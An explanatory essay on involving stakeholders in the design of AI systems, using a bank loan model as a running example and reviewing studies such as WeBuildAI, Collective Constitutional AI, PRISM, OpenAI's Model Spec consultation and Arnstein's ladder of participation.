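Conventional software has many of the same faults. The twelve-month rule is a convenient stand-in for a dependable income, and the committee may never have thought of it as a judgement about seasonal workers. Programmers also change conventional software after release, and the conditions in which it is used change too. If rents rise sharply, an income of four times the repayments may no longer be enough to live on, even though the code is the same.

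The difference is one of degree for the label and the threshold. Choosing a label and writing the twelve-month rule are both value judgements, but the label's effects are harder to see. A charity can work out whom the rule excludes by reading it, whereas researchers needed the records of nearly 50,000 patients to discover whom the cost label disadvantaged. Drift is also a matter of degree, although retraining can change a model's decisions about many kinds of applicant at once without anyone recording what changed.

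Underspecification comes closest to a difference in kind. If two programmers separately turn the bank's three rules into code, their programs should approve the same people. If they don't, either somebody has made a mistake or a rule was unclear. But two training runs can produce models that give different decisions for many applicants even though nobody has made a mistake. Interviews held before training can't resolve these differences, because nobody yet knows where the models will differ.

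The bank could hold some of its interviews after training but before release. It could train ten models that score similarly, compare how they treat seasonal workers, and ask applicants and the charity which differences they would accept.

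## The view that people's judgements should train the system directly

Supporters of this view would include people's judgements in a system's training examples, instead of writing requirements that a data science team may never connect to a label or a formula. For example, a bank that asks applicants to choose between ten finished models could also ask for their judgements earlier and use those judgements to train a model.

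The approach suits people who know what they want but can't put it into words. In TNO's workshops, one group struggled to name values, while another could mark acceptable advice with coloured chips. The approach also works for large numbers of people, because a program can combine a thousand rankings almost as easily as ten. *Stakeholder Participation in AI* (2021) mentions the objection that value sensitive design makes participation unmanageably large, and lists combining preferences mathematically as another way to involve stakeholders.

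People's judgements can't replace all the records a system learns from. A bank can't settle by vote whether an applicant will repay, because that is a question of fact. But records of past loans don't show how many creditworthy people the bank should refuse in order to avoid one default, which is a question of value.

### Personal models that vote

412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, collects food that shops would otherwise waste. Its dispatchers choose an organisation to receive each donation, and volunteers drive the food there. The dispatchers often chose whichever organisation was convenient, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. Sending food to the nearest organisation saves driving, but many donors are in wealthier areas, so poorer neighbourhoods can receive less.

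In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) let the charity's stakeholders decide how to balance need against distance. The 23 participants were three staff members, eight employees of recipient organisations, six volunteers (counting a couple as one) and six employees of donors. The factors to consider, such as travel time, the local poverty rate and the weeks since an organisation last received food, came from earlier interviews. Each participant then chose which organisation should get a donation from each of 40 to 50 imaginary pairs.

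From these choices, a program fitted a personal model for each participant. The model gives an organisation a score:

u = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

Each x is a factor, scaled from 0 to 1, and each β is the weight the participant seems to give it. Suppose a volunteer's weights are 3 for poverty and −2 for travel time. A pantry with a poverty value of 0.8 and a travel value of 0.5 scores 1.4. A school programme with values of 0.2 and 0.1 scores 0.4. People aren't perfectly consistent, so the method adds random variation to each score. If that variation has a standard deviation of 1, the model gives the volunteer about a 76% chance of choosing the pantry. Training searches for the weights that best explain all the participant's choices.

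When a donation arrives, every personal model ranks all the organisations that could take it, and the Borda count combines the rankings. With m organisations, the one a model ranks first gets m − 1 points, the second gets m − 2, and the last gets none. The organisation with the most points wins. Suppose three models rank a pantry first, a shelter second and a school programme third, and two rank the shelter first, the school second and the pantry third. The pantry gets 6 points (3 × 2), the shelter gets 7 (3 × 1 + 2 × 2) and the school gets 2. The shelter wins because no model ranks it last, even though three of the five rank the pantry first.

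The votes were weighted by role, as all but one of the participants who discussed the question thought they should be. Their average answer gave 46% of the vote to the charity's staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Each staff member's model therefore had about five times the influence of a recipient organisation's.

The researchers ran the finished system on 1,760 past donations. They measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 when every organisation gets the same number of donations and 100 when one gets them all.

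| Measure | Dispatchers | Combined personal models |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 68 | 42 |
| Median poverty rate around the recipient | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

These results are good, but they don't show that the voting produced them, because Lee and colleagues compared their system only with the dispatchers and with random choice. A program that checked every organisation for distance and poverty might have beaten busy dispatchers even if the researchers had set the weights themselves.

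The study also gives evidence on whether the models represented people. Participants could write their own scoring rules, and of the 15 who compared their rule with the model learned from their choices, ten preferred the model. For the 14 participants with full results, the learned models matched an average of 83% of their answers to 50 new pairs, compared with 78% for the written rules. One volunteer's learned model matched only 56% of her answers, little better than chance, while her written rule matched 80%.

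Writing a rule and comparing pairs sometimes produced different values for the same person. One staff member favoured poverty and income when she wrote her rule, but travel time when she compared pairs, because the pairs reminded her of daily operations. She kept the learned model because she found it more practical. A shelter director chose his rule, although it matched only 76% of his answers and the learned model matched 90%, because he thought that policy should follow from principles, not from case-by-case decisions. He considered the list of requirements, which proponents of this view would skip, a better statement of his values than his own choices.

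### Principles written by the public

Lee's method needs a short list of factors, which a chatbot doesn't have. Developers usually shape a language model's behaviour with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of responses and choose the better one, a second model learns to predict their choices, and a training program adjusts the language model to produce responses that the second model scores more highly.

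Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic, replaces many of those human choices with written principles, known as a constitution. A language model picks which of two responses better fits a principle, and these picks guide the training. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate a list of principles more easily than the opaque choices of paid raters.

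In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked members of the public to supply the principles. They recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region, but not by race, which the survey company's tools did not cover. They screened out people who had never heard of generative AI, after a pilot without this filter produced poor data.

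Participants voted on statements about how an AI should behave, and could add their own once they had cast at least 30 votes. The researchers provided 21 starting statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. After the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and anything hateful or irrelevant, 275 statements were left. They counted "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because changing a constitution can't give a model the means to do it.

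A program then grouped participants who had voted alike and found two groups. (The paper gives their sizes as 708 and 386, which add up to 92 more people than the sample contained.) The researchers ranked each statement, s, by its group-aware consensus:

GAC(s) = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

Here P(agree | group A) is the estimated chance that a random member of group A agrees with the statement. If 95% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller group agree, the score is 0.38, although about three quarters of all participants agree. The researchers took statements from the top of the ranking until they had 95 separate ideas, the number in Anthropic's constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723, so a statement with equal support in both groups needed about 85% agreement.

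*Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that this is still a kind of majority rule. The score is much stricter than a simple majority, but it protects only the groups that the program finds. A statement opposed by one in ten people in each group scores 0.81 and gets in, even if those opponents are the people it affects most.

The researchers reworded the successful statements as instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". About half the ideas in the public's version also appeared in Anthropic's constitution. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid.

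Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitution.

| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Language understanding test | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics test | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, from raters' choices | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, from raters' choices | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The last two rows use Elo scores, which come from chess. A lead of 22 points means winning about 53% of comparisons, so raters saw little difference. (The paper's text calls the last measure harmlessness but its table calls it harmfulness, which would reverse the result.)

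The clearest difference was on a test of social bias, which measures whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question gives too little information to answer it. The public model was less biased in all nine categories, and the improvement was comparatively large for disability, which fits the public's emphasis on accessibility. But the researchers trained only one model of each kind, using the same random seeds. D'Amour and colleagues had found that changing only the seed could greatly change a model's gender stereotypes, so some of the difference could be chance.

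The public model also behaved differently on contested subjects. Asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained at length why scientists think it was real, while the other model refused to answer. On political survey questions, its answers resembled Americans' own answers less than the other model's did, by two to three percentage points for every political group. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion. The public had asked for impartiality, and an impartial model would express fewer of the opinions that people give in surveys.

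Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether a model follows its constitution, and they left the model to handle conflicts between principles. *C3AI* (2025) noted that earlier research had not yet examined how closely such models follow individual principles.

The exercise had a small effect on Anthropic's products. When the company released its Claude 3 models in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from this research, on respect for disability rights, to the models' constitution. In January 2026 it replaced its list of principles with a long document, written by its own staff, that explains the reasons behind the principles.

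### Ratings linked to the people who gave them

Human feedback often reaches developers without a record of who gave it. A model trained on that feedback learns the preferences of an average rater, and nobody can check whether some groups disagreed. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) links ratings to pseudonymous profiles of the raters.

They recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Each participant filled in a survey about their background, their values and how they thought an AI should behave, then held up to six conversations with language models. Some conversations could be on any topic, while others were about the participant's values or issues that divide their community. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The highest-rated model continued the conversation.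 The dataset contains 8,011 conversations with 21 models.

The participants broadly agreed that an AI should be factual, fluent and helpful, with average importance scores of 86 to 89 out of 100. They were divided on whether it should reflect their own values, with an average score of 54 and answers spread widely on both sides. Model rankings also depended on who did the rating. One model ranked seven places lower among participants from Asia than overall, and another ranked seven places higher among those from Africa. Some of this may be due to what people chose to talk about, but differences remained even when people had asked the same question, such as whether God exists.

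Kirk and colleagues used the ratings to simulate what happens when a small group chooses a model for everyone. They drew groups of 10 to 100 people, let each group pick its favourite, and measured how the wider population rated it. Smaller groups tended to make worse choices. In the American sample, groups of 100 men chose worse for the population than mixed groups of 100. Groups of 100 white people seemed to choose slightly better than mixed groups for the whole population on average, but worse for people who were not white.

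Even the most popular model in PRISM's American sample was a participant's first choice only 45% of the time when it was one of four shown. This result supports pluralistic alignment, which aims to make AI systems serve people with different values instead of fitting everyone to a single set. Developers could use the linked ratings to personalise a model or to find answers that different groups accept. PRISM doesn't show that either approach would work, because Kirk and colleagues didn't train a new model on the ratings.

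### Public views on OpenAI's Model Spec

The largest developers now publish written descriptions of how their models should behave. OpenAI calls its description the Model Spec. According to *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI ran pilot studies with about 1,000 people while working on an early version. It reported on a fuller exercise in August 2025.

For that exercise, described in OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), the company recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. All could read English. Each person ranked four possible responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts that OpenAI had selected and explained the rankings, but didn't review the Spec itself. A language model then ranked the same responses by applying the Spec.

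The participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how the ranking model read the Spec, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the Spec's wording.

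Researchers and a language model turned the disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI adopted some, postponed others and set some aside on principle or because they weren't feasible. It was more willing to change defaults, which users and developers can override, than rules they can't. It didn't show participants the final proposals, so it couldn't confirm that it had understood their views.

The public's judgements therefore reach the model indirectly, through the staff who write the Spec and the engineers who train models to follow it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that anyone at the company can propose changes and that "cross-functional stakeholders", apparently meaning staff from different departments, approve the final text. It also says public feedback has led to many changes. OpenAI defends written rules by arguing that intelligence alone can't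 determine the right trade-off between values. If the only rule were to be helpful and safe, people would have nothing specific to debate, and the model would make the decisions.

In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* attributes the change to models taking more consequential actions and needing good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The update added guidance on context, oversight and human agency (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026) and dropped most of the rules on style (Constantin, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, 2026). OpenAI still writes the Spec and sets its boundaries.

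Naming five values identifies them, but specifying them means deciding, for example, what "care" requires when it conflicts with what a user has asked for. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't show what the Spec requires in hard cases. Research cited in *C3AI* suggests this matters because specific principles give finer control over a model's behaviour, although a few general ones can make it relatively harmless. OpenAI also says that its current models don't yet fully meet the new Spec, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026).

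### Whose judgements, and on which questions

All these methods specify values only for the people asked. *Which Humans?* (Mihalcea, Andalibi and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers who call their AI human-centred still have to decide which humans they mean. The people who eat the food that 412 Food Rescue delivers had no models of their own because, Lee and colleagues explain, they knew little about how the service worked and the charity had no contact details for them. Employees of the recipient organisations, whom Alexander would call surrogates, spoke for them instead. PRISM and OpenAI's survey both left out anyone who didn't know English.

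A representative sample doesn't solve the problem, because it represents groups in proportion to their size, not how much they have at stake. If 2% of adults are seasonal workers, a sample of 1,002 contains about 20 of them. Suppose the bank used group-aware consensus to choose principles for lending, and all 20 objected to one that everyone else supported. Even if they were all in the smaller of Huang's two groups, the principle would still score about 0.95. To give them more influence, the bank would have to recruit more of them, so it would still need to identify them as stakeholders first.

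Participants can also answer only the questions they are asked. *What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?* makes this objection using the example of software that assigns pupils to schools. It argues that participation based on individual preferences can hold back progress towards social justice, and calls for more expressive forms. For example, a parent can rank the schools on offer but can't use the ranking to ask for a better school nearby. At the bank, a ski instructor could compare hundreds of pairs of applicants and still have no way to suggest that the bank collect repayments only in winter. Huang's participants had more freedom because they could write their own statements, though the researchers decided which ones were relevant.

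Defenders can reply that workshops have the same limits with far fewer people. TNO's two groups of three worked mostly from material the researchers had chosen. In *Co-Producing AI*, Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) criticise most projects for involving people in a single phase and leaving experts to define the problem. They propose involving citizens throughout a system's life, but the four workshops that helped them develop the proposal had only 20 participants, 15 of whom were researchers or industry practitioners. Survey results are also much easier to check than an analyst's summary of a conversation. Huang and colleagues, Kirk and colleagues and OpenAI all published their data, so other researchers can combine the answers differently and see what changes.

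The reply is convincing about how many people can be consulted, but less so about what they are asked. TNO's participants could at least add shortness of breath on a blank card. If a thousand people had only ranked the prepared cards, the researchers would have learned very precisely how much pain mattered but nothing about breathing. The two methods work better in sequence. Lee and colleagues took their factors from interviews before asking anyone to compare pairs. The bank could likewise learn about winter repayments in a workshop with seasonal workers, then ask a much larger group of applicants whether they would want them.

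## The view that the real question is who decides

Suppose the bank does both. The seasonal workers ask to repay only in winter, most applicants support the idea, and an analyst turns it into a clear requirement. The head of lending then rejects it because it would delay the bank's income, and the rejection is final. A company that follows value-based engineering should be willing to abandon a system over ethical concerns, but the company makes that decision too.

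Some researchers conclude that a complete list of stakeholders and a careful model of their values change little unless those people can alter the system's purpose or stop it. A company can know exactly whom its system affects and what they value, and still have good commercial reasons to do something else. Consultation doesn't remove that conflict of interest, and it usually starts after somebody has decided what the system is for. Borrowers might have persuaded the CarCorp team to treat low credit scores more gently, but the company would still have sold their details to dealers. Consultation can even make matters worse by letting the company say that it listened.

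The salience model predicts that managers will overlook a seasonal worker because she lacks power. People who think the real question is who decides treat her lack of power as the problem to solve.

### Arnstein's ladder

The best-known scale for this kind of power comes from city planning. In *A Ladder Of Citizen Participation*, Arnstein (1969) drew on her experience as chief adviser on citizen participation to Model Cities, an American federal programme for poor neighbourhoods. She defined citizen participation as citizen power and ranked it on eight rungs by how much residents could determine the outcome.

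| Band | Rung | What it might look like at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Citizen power | 8. Citizen control | Borrowers own and run the lender |
| | 7. Delegated power | Applicants hold most seats on the committee that sets lending policy |
| | 6. Partnership | The bank and an applicants' association must agree before the model changes |
| Tokenism | 5. Placation | Two seasonal workers sit on a board where managers have the majority |
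| | 4. Consultation | The bank surveys applicants about fairness |
| | 3. Informing | The bank publishes a leaflet about the model |
| Nonparticipation | 2. Therapy | The bank sends refused applicants on a budgeting course and leaves the refusals alone |
| | 1. Manipulation | An advisory board of applicants exists mainly for publicity |

Arnstein's examples show consultation working badly. In New Haven, officials told 300 residents that their meeting was itself "participation in planning", then asked for a show of hands on items that hardly anyone would oppose, such as a health clinic. In surveys elsewhere, poor mothers asked for small playgrounds without knowing that free health insurance was an option.

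Philadelphia, by contrast, formed a partnership with its residents. Community leaders threatened to protest against the city's grant application, so officials let them rewrite part of it. The residents' council gained five of the eleven seats on the policy committee and more than $20,000 a month, which paid for its own planners and organisers, among other things. No plan could go to the city council until the residents had reviewed it and the two sides had negotiated their differences, although the city council kept the final veto. Arnstein reports that about 15 of the first 75 Model Cities shared power to a significant degree, all but one of them in response to angry demands from residents.

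Consultation sometimes works. Planners in Denver assumed that residents who paid high prices at local shops needed consumer education. The residents explained that the shopkeepers also gave credit and cashed their cheques, and the two sides agreed to set up new credit institutions instead. Arnstein objects that consultation does not guarantee such a result.

She calls the ladder a simplification, since neither officials nor residents are a single bloc and the real world might have 150 rungs. The ladder also measures who has power, not whether they use it well. Her evidence on results is thin, partly because the programmes were new. One success she cites, an Alabama farmers' cooperative with about $1 million in grants, earned its 1,150 members a total of $52,000 from new crops in its first year, or about $45 each.

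Researchers have since adapted the ladder to AI. In *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*, Suresh, Gray and colleagues (2024) use a version by Delgado and colleagues with four levels: consultation, inclusion, collaboration and ownership. They rate ordinary human feedback, in which raters compare pairs of responses, as consultation in every respect. Collective Constitutional AI rates higher on who takes part and why, because members of the public wrote and voted on principles. But they still rate it as consultation on what was at stake, because the public had no say over the other training data or the model's uses. TNO's workshops would probably get a similar rating. The personal models at 412 Food Rescue are harder to place, since they vote on every donation but the charity could presumably switch them off.

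### Participation as show and as unpaid work

"Participation-washing" means presenting a project as participatory when the people involved have little real say. *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane, Moss and colleagues, 2020) warns machine-learning researchers against it with an example from city planning. Some cities require a public workshop before they approve a development, but the experts who hold it may ignore what people say. A law that merely required AI companies to hold workshops could have the same result.

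Sloane and colleagues also argue that billions of people already participate in machine learning by doing work it depends on, often without pay or consent. Strangers took the photographs in ImageNet, a dataset behind many image-recognition systems, and online workers labelled them. Web users classify pictures to prove that they are human. Sloane and colleagues want companies to ask for consent, offer an alternative and pay those who choose to contribute.

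The demand is reasonable, but "participation" is an odd word for work that people don't know they are doing. In *Power to the People?* (2022), Birhane, Isaac and colleagues hold that people can participate only if they know they are doing so. This narrower meaning is safer because, if everyone whose data trains a model counted as a participant, the bank could call its loan model participatory on the grounds that it learned from thousands of past borrowers.

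Sloane and colleagues instead prefer long-term partnerships that benefit both sides. They doubt companies can manage this, because a product earns more as it spreads to new places, but each new place needs new partners and a budget for working with them.

### People whose data the system uses

In *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025) interviewed three researchers, three developers, three activists and three data workers about their part in AI. They use "secondary stakeholders" to mean people who influence AI systems but have no direct contract with one. The group includes many data subjects but also people who build AI, so it differs from indirect stakeholders in the usual sense.

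Ajmani and colleagues replace Arnstein's eight rungs with three steps, each of which depends on the one before:

1. Informedness: people know enough to decide whether to take part.
2. Consent: they can agree or refuse without coercion.
3. Agency: they can shape what comes of their participation.

They then describe three typical situations. The reluctant data contributor would withdraw her data if she could. Sabrina (all the names are pseudonyms) is a volunteer moderator on a website whose content trains language models. She knows this and dislikes it, but her only way to refuse is to leave a community she cares about. Fiona, a paid moderator, took a job the company had described as possibly "slightly challenging", and then had to watch gruesome videos of the war in her home country. She didn't realise that her work was training an AI system. By contrast, Falen, who labels therapy sessions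 for a mental-health company, can turn down a session she finds too distressing.

The activist fights for information, consent and agency on other people's behalf, often after a bad experience of her own. Katie used to label images online, and stopped when one of her tasks was to tag photographs of border crossings. She now campaigns for data workers' rights.

The well-intentioned practitioner tries to give people all three but can't reach most of them. Sean, who builds farming tools, could consult farmers at every major stage because he knew who they were. Maddie trains models on large public datasets and can't ask each contributor for consent. She writes articles for them instead, but doesn't know whether they read the articles. Sabrina thinks the websites could ask for consent but have no reason to.

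A sample of twelve people, recruited partly through activists' mailing lists, can't show how common reluctance is. Agency over one's own data is also a much smaller power than Arnstein had in mind. If a ski instructor withdrew her repayment record from the bank, the model would still score ski instructors, but with one fewer example of one who repaid.

### Refusing as a group

A group can refuse more effectively, as Birhane and colleagues show with a Māori project in New Zealand. In 2018, Māori speakers recorded and labelled 300 hours of their language in ten days, enough to build speech-recognition tools. They kept the recordings from companies and insisted that Māori people build any technology based on them and benefit most from it.

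More than 400 people from over 20 countries joined an open online community to improve machine translation for African languages. Members voted on meeting agendas, moved freely between roles and produced tests for translating English into 39 languages. Birhane and colleagues warn that companies with more computing power could take this work and make most of the money from it.

The Māori speakers had leverage because they held something developers wanted. Refused loan applicants have much less, since the bank can do without them.

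Birhane and colleagues support participation but see limits to it. A company's workshop can't replace democratic politics, especially where the state can use force, because citizens need to be able to hold decision-makers to account. Whoever is invited, some people are left out, typically those who are worst off. And many benefits of participation, such as confidence and new skills, come slowly and are hard to measure. Birhane and colleagues suggest that the measures may be at fault. They may be right, but without better measures it is hard to tell a process that gave people influence from one they merely enjoyed.

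### Whether to predict at all

In child welfare, the state can use force to remove children from their parents. By 2022, child welfare agencies in at least seven American states were using or introducing predictive risk models. These models use government records to estimate how likely a family is to have an outcome that serves as a proxy for abuse or neglect. Staff use the scores when deciding which families to investigate.

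An earlier research team, working with an agency, had asked people about particular design choices and recommended more transparency and better communication. Stapleton, Lee and colleagues worked independently and asked whether agencies should use predictive models at all, in *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare* (2022). They held seven online workshops with 35 people, mostly caseworkers and parents with experience of the system. Of the 32 who answered a survey, 19 disagreed that the models would lead to better outcomes, five agreed and eight were neutral.

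Participants proposed using the same data to evaluate the agencies. One said that six past cases against a family mean the agency failed to help it six times. Others suggested a tool to help teachers and other professionals recognize when not to report a family. They also wanted smaller caseloads, better training and money paid directly to families, none of which requires a model. These ideas probably wouldn't have come up in a workshop about which inputs the model should use.

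The participants didn't all agree. One wanted to keep the agencies and abolish the models, while two wanted the reverse. Another thought the models could reduce individual caseworkers' bias until larger reforms took place.

Stapleton and colleagues conclude that agencies should not use the models at all, which goes further than their evidence. They recruited through their own contacts, including an organisation for affected parents. Only one participant had grown up in foster care, only one had been adopted, and none were under 18. Children may have the most to lose if an agency investigates too little, and parents can't be assumed to speak for them on that. The workshops do show that many people with close knowledge of the system reject something earlier research had treated as settled.

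Because Stapleton and colleagues worked independently of agencies, they could ask any question they liked, but they accept that agencies have no reason to listen to the answers. Researchers who work with an agency may have more influence, but over a narrower set of choices. Parents and teachers in St. Paul, Minnesota, had more success by organising, and blocked an algorithm meant to identify children at risk of entering the juvenile justice system.

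### Layers between a general model and its uses

A group that wants to influence a chatbot will also find it difficult because the underlying model serves thousands of other purposes. Suresh and colleagues argue that this creates a "participatory ceiling", because the company that controls the model has little incentive to share control, and people can't contribute much local knowledge to a system meant for every setting. A teacher, for example, can say more about an AI tutor in her own classroom than about whether AI in general should put respect above clarity.

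They propose two layers above the general model, or "foundation". The "subfloor" holds shared data, tests and rules for one field, such as medicine, and organisations like charities, unions or local governments would mostly own it. The "surface" is a particular use, where the people affected can help shape the tool or reject it.

For software that writes up doctors' conversations with patients, patient groups could pool recordings of different dialects, improve a shared speech model and check it for known risks. Each clinic and its patients would then decide whether to use the model. No clinic would have to collect all the recordings itself.

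The proposal gives people more power in some fields than in others. A journalists' union could bargain with AI companies because its members and their publishers have copyright claims over the articles. In finance, Suresh and colleagues imagine hotlines for people whose card payments a fraud detector wrongly blocks, and working groups that turn the complaints into guidance. They suggest organising these groups around the payment card industry's standards council. Companies' lawyers and risk managers would receive the guidance, but the proposal doesn't oblige them to follow it, so the arrangement counts as consultation on Arnstein's ladder.

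All three examples are hypothetical. Suresh and colleagues acknowledge that extra layers could make it less clear who is responsible for harm, that a very large subfloor could become another centre of power, and that participation takes up people's time.

### Community authority in requirements engineering

Some requirements engineers have tried to build community authority into their own process. *REConnect* (Damian, Ghimire and colleagues, 2025) bases its method on 26 student software projects with communities in Canada and Nepal. The method's three principles are to build trust, design together with stakeholders, and empower users as "agents of change".

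One project served a hospital in Rukum, a remote district of Nepal that has no blood transfusion centre. The team had planned an app where donors would register themselves. After visiting and talking to staff, village elders and health volunteers, they learned that many people feared giving blood and few were comfortable with digital tools. They redesigned the system with hospital staff, the Red Cross and ward leaders, who are local political figures. Requests for blood now go to the ward leaders, who contact donors personally. The ward leaders received training, joined a formal committee to coordinate donations, and later proposed extending the system to maternal health and emergency transport.

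The users gained a continuing role in running the system, which few requirements engineering methods provide. But the new authority went mainly to people who already had some. Ward leaders report to the mayor, and a donor who distrusts them may be no better off. Damian and colleagues also ran the programme they were assessing, and did not compare it with projects that used another method. They checked their principles with representatives of four community partners, who agreed.

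The Rukum system is conventional software, so ward leaders can see what it does with a request. Applicants with the same authority over the bank's loan model would need help to find out how it treats them. Arnstein describes residents in Providence who accepted an unfair plan for playgrounds after an official gave them a technical explanation that most didn't understand. Philadelphia's residents could pay their own experts, and an applicants' committee would similarly probably need its own data scientist.

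### Deadlock, representation and vetoes

Developers object that they need decisions they can act on. Stapleton and colleagues let each workshop list its ideas without having to agree, which suits research but gives a software team contradictory instructions. Suresh and colleagues accept that companies find it hard to fit varied feedback into engineering. Supporters can answer that "don't build it" is a clear instruction, and that partnership in Arnstein's sense includes agreed ways to settle a deadlock. That is fair, but such arrangements take time to negotiate, and a product team may have only a few months.

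Participants may also represent only themselves. Arnstein cites a government study which found that residents involved in most Model Cities programmes came more from the upwardly mobile working class than from the unemployed, the young or the poorest. This objection applies at least as strongly to managers and data scientists, whom no applicant chose, but it matters more as participants gain power. A seasonal worker who gives an unusual opinion in an interview does little harm, but the same worker with a deciding vote could block a change that most seasonal workers want. Philadelphia's council was a federation of neighbourhood organisations, so residents at least had someone to complain to.

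The objection to vetoes is the most serious. If ten groups have a stake in a new loan model and each independently has an 80% chance of accepting it, the chance that all ten accept is only about 11% (0.8¹⁰). Vetoes also favour the status quo. If the bank wanted to drop the twelve-month rule, shareholders worried about defaults could block the change, and the bank would go on refusing seasonal workers.

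Other fields have intermediate rules. *Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance* (Jauhar, Phalnikar and colleagues, 2024) describes an Indian law that requires the state to get the consent of 80% of affected families before it acquires land for a private company's project with a public purpose. This lets a large minority of families stop a project without giving any single family a veto.

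The same rule would do little for seasonal workers at the bank because a group that small could all object and still lose, as with group-aware consensus. The bank could require 80% support within each seriously affected group, but that would bring back something close to a veto for each group.

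## Can everyone affected be listed before release?

A rule requiring 80% support within each seriously affected group works only if the bank knows which groups those are. The same is true of most other ways of giving seasonal workers a say in the loan model.

The list can name groups, such as past borrowers, rather than individuals. Next year's loan applicants belong on it, although most of them don't yet know that they will apply.

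### Six roles for a learned system

Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, drew up a list of roles specifically for machine learning. They wanted to know who needs to understand a system's output, and thought the answer depended on each person's relationship to the system. By discussing many scenarios, they arrived at six roles:

- Creators own or build the system.
- Operators give it inputs and receive its outputs.
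- Executors make decisions based on what the operators pass on.
- Decision subjects are the people those decisions affect.
- Data subjects are the people whose personal data trained the model.
- Examiners audit or investigate the system.

One person can have several roles. Someone who asks a phone app for a driving route is its operator, executor and decision subject. It can also be unclear who has a role. Tomsett and colleagues debated whether the doctor or the patient is the executor when software recommends a treatment, since the doctor decides what to offer but the patient can refuse it.

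One of their scenarios is a loan model, which Zednik (2019) works through in more detail in *Solving the Black Box Problem*. Bank tellers are operators because they enter the applicant's data, and the back-office staff who accept or refuse the application are executors. At the imaginary bank, the executor is the manager who set the approval threshold at 0.9, because the clerk only passes on the result. A refused applicant therefore needs to persuade the manager, even though they meet the clerk.

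The UK Ministry of Defence uses the same six headings in a stakeholder identification tool for AI. The toolkit containing it is not public, according to *Supporting Resources*, but a public guidance card, *Who or what should be considered stakeholders for AI-enabled systems?*, explains the headings. The card counts procurement managers and training staff as creators. Its examples of data subjects include people who post on social media and people whose pictures are in open databases.

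The card also acknowledges that a team may be unable to consult some of the people on its list. Ministry employees are fairly easy to reach if the system allocates their job postings. If the system analyses surveillance, the decision subjects may be enemy soldiers, whom the team may be unable to engage directly. The card also gives civilians living in the area of operations as an example of decision subjects. They may have more at stake than the employees but would probably be much harder to consult.

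### What the roles add at the bank

The table compares the six roles with the onion-model map of the bank's rule-based software.

| Role | Who has it in the learned system | On the earlier map? |
|---|---|---|
| Creator | Data scientists who choose the records, inputs, label and objective | Only programmers and testers |
| Operator | Clerks who type in applications | Yes |
| Executor | The manager who sets the threshold | The head of lending is there, but as the purchaser |
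| Decision subject | Applicants | Yes, as beneficiaries or negative stakeholders |
| Data subject | Past borrowers whose records trained the model | No |
| Examiner | The regulator, the financial ombudsman, an applicant's lawyer | Only the regulator |

Data subjects are the most important addition. Under the written rules, one borrower's repayments did not affect how the software treated the next applicant. Once the bank trains a model on those repayments, they influence whether strangers get loans. Tomsett and colleagues point out that data subjects may have moral objections to this as well as concerns about privacy. For example, a ski instructor who defaulted after breaking her leg might not want her default to count against other ski instructors.

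A borrower could ask the bank to delete her record, but the effect would depend on the kind of model. A neural network keeps its weights until someone retrains it, so what it learned from her record would remain. A nearest-neighbour model compares each applicant directly with the most similar past cases, so it would stop using her record at once. A requirement that borrowers can withdraw their data therefore has to specify whether the bank must also retrain the model, which nobody would have needed to settle for rule-based software.

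The six roles still miss some people. Suppose the bank refused another ski instructor five years ago under the twelve-month rule. She has no repayment record, so she isn't a data subject of a model trained on past borrowers. If she never applies again, she isn't a decision subject either. Yet the model has so little data on seasonal workers because people like her were refused. The roles also miss the fraudsters on the earlier map and, unless the analyst interprets "decision subject" broadly, borrowers' families. It makes sense to use the six roles alongside the onion model because each helps the analyst identify people the other leaves out.

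### What each person knows

*Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) criticises lists of this kind for mixing up what people know with what they need. "Executor" can cover both a doctor and a patient, who need very different explanations of the same output. The lists also tend to treat roles as fixed, although people's needs change as they get used to a system.

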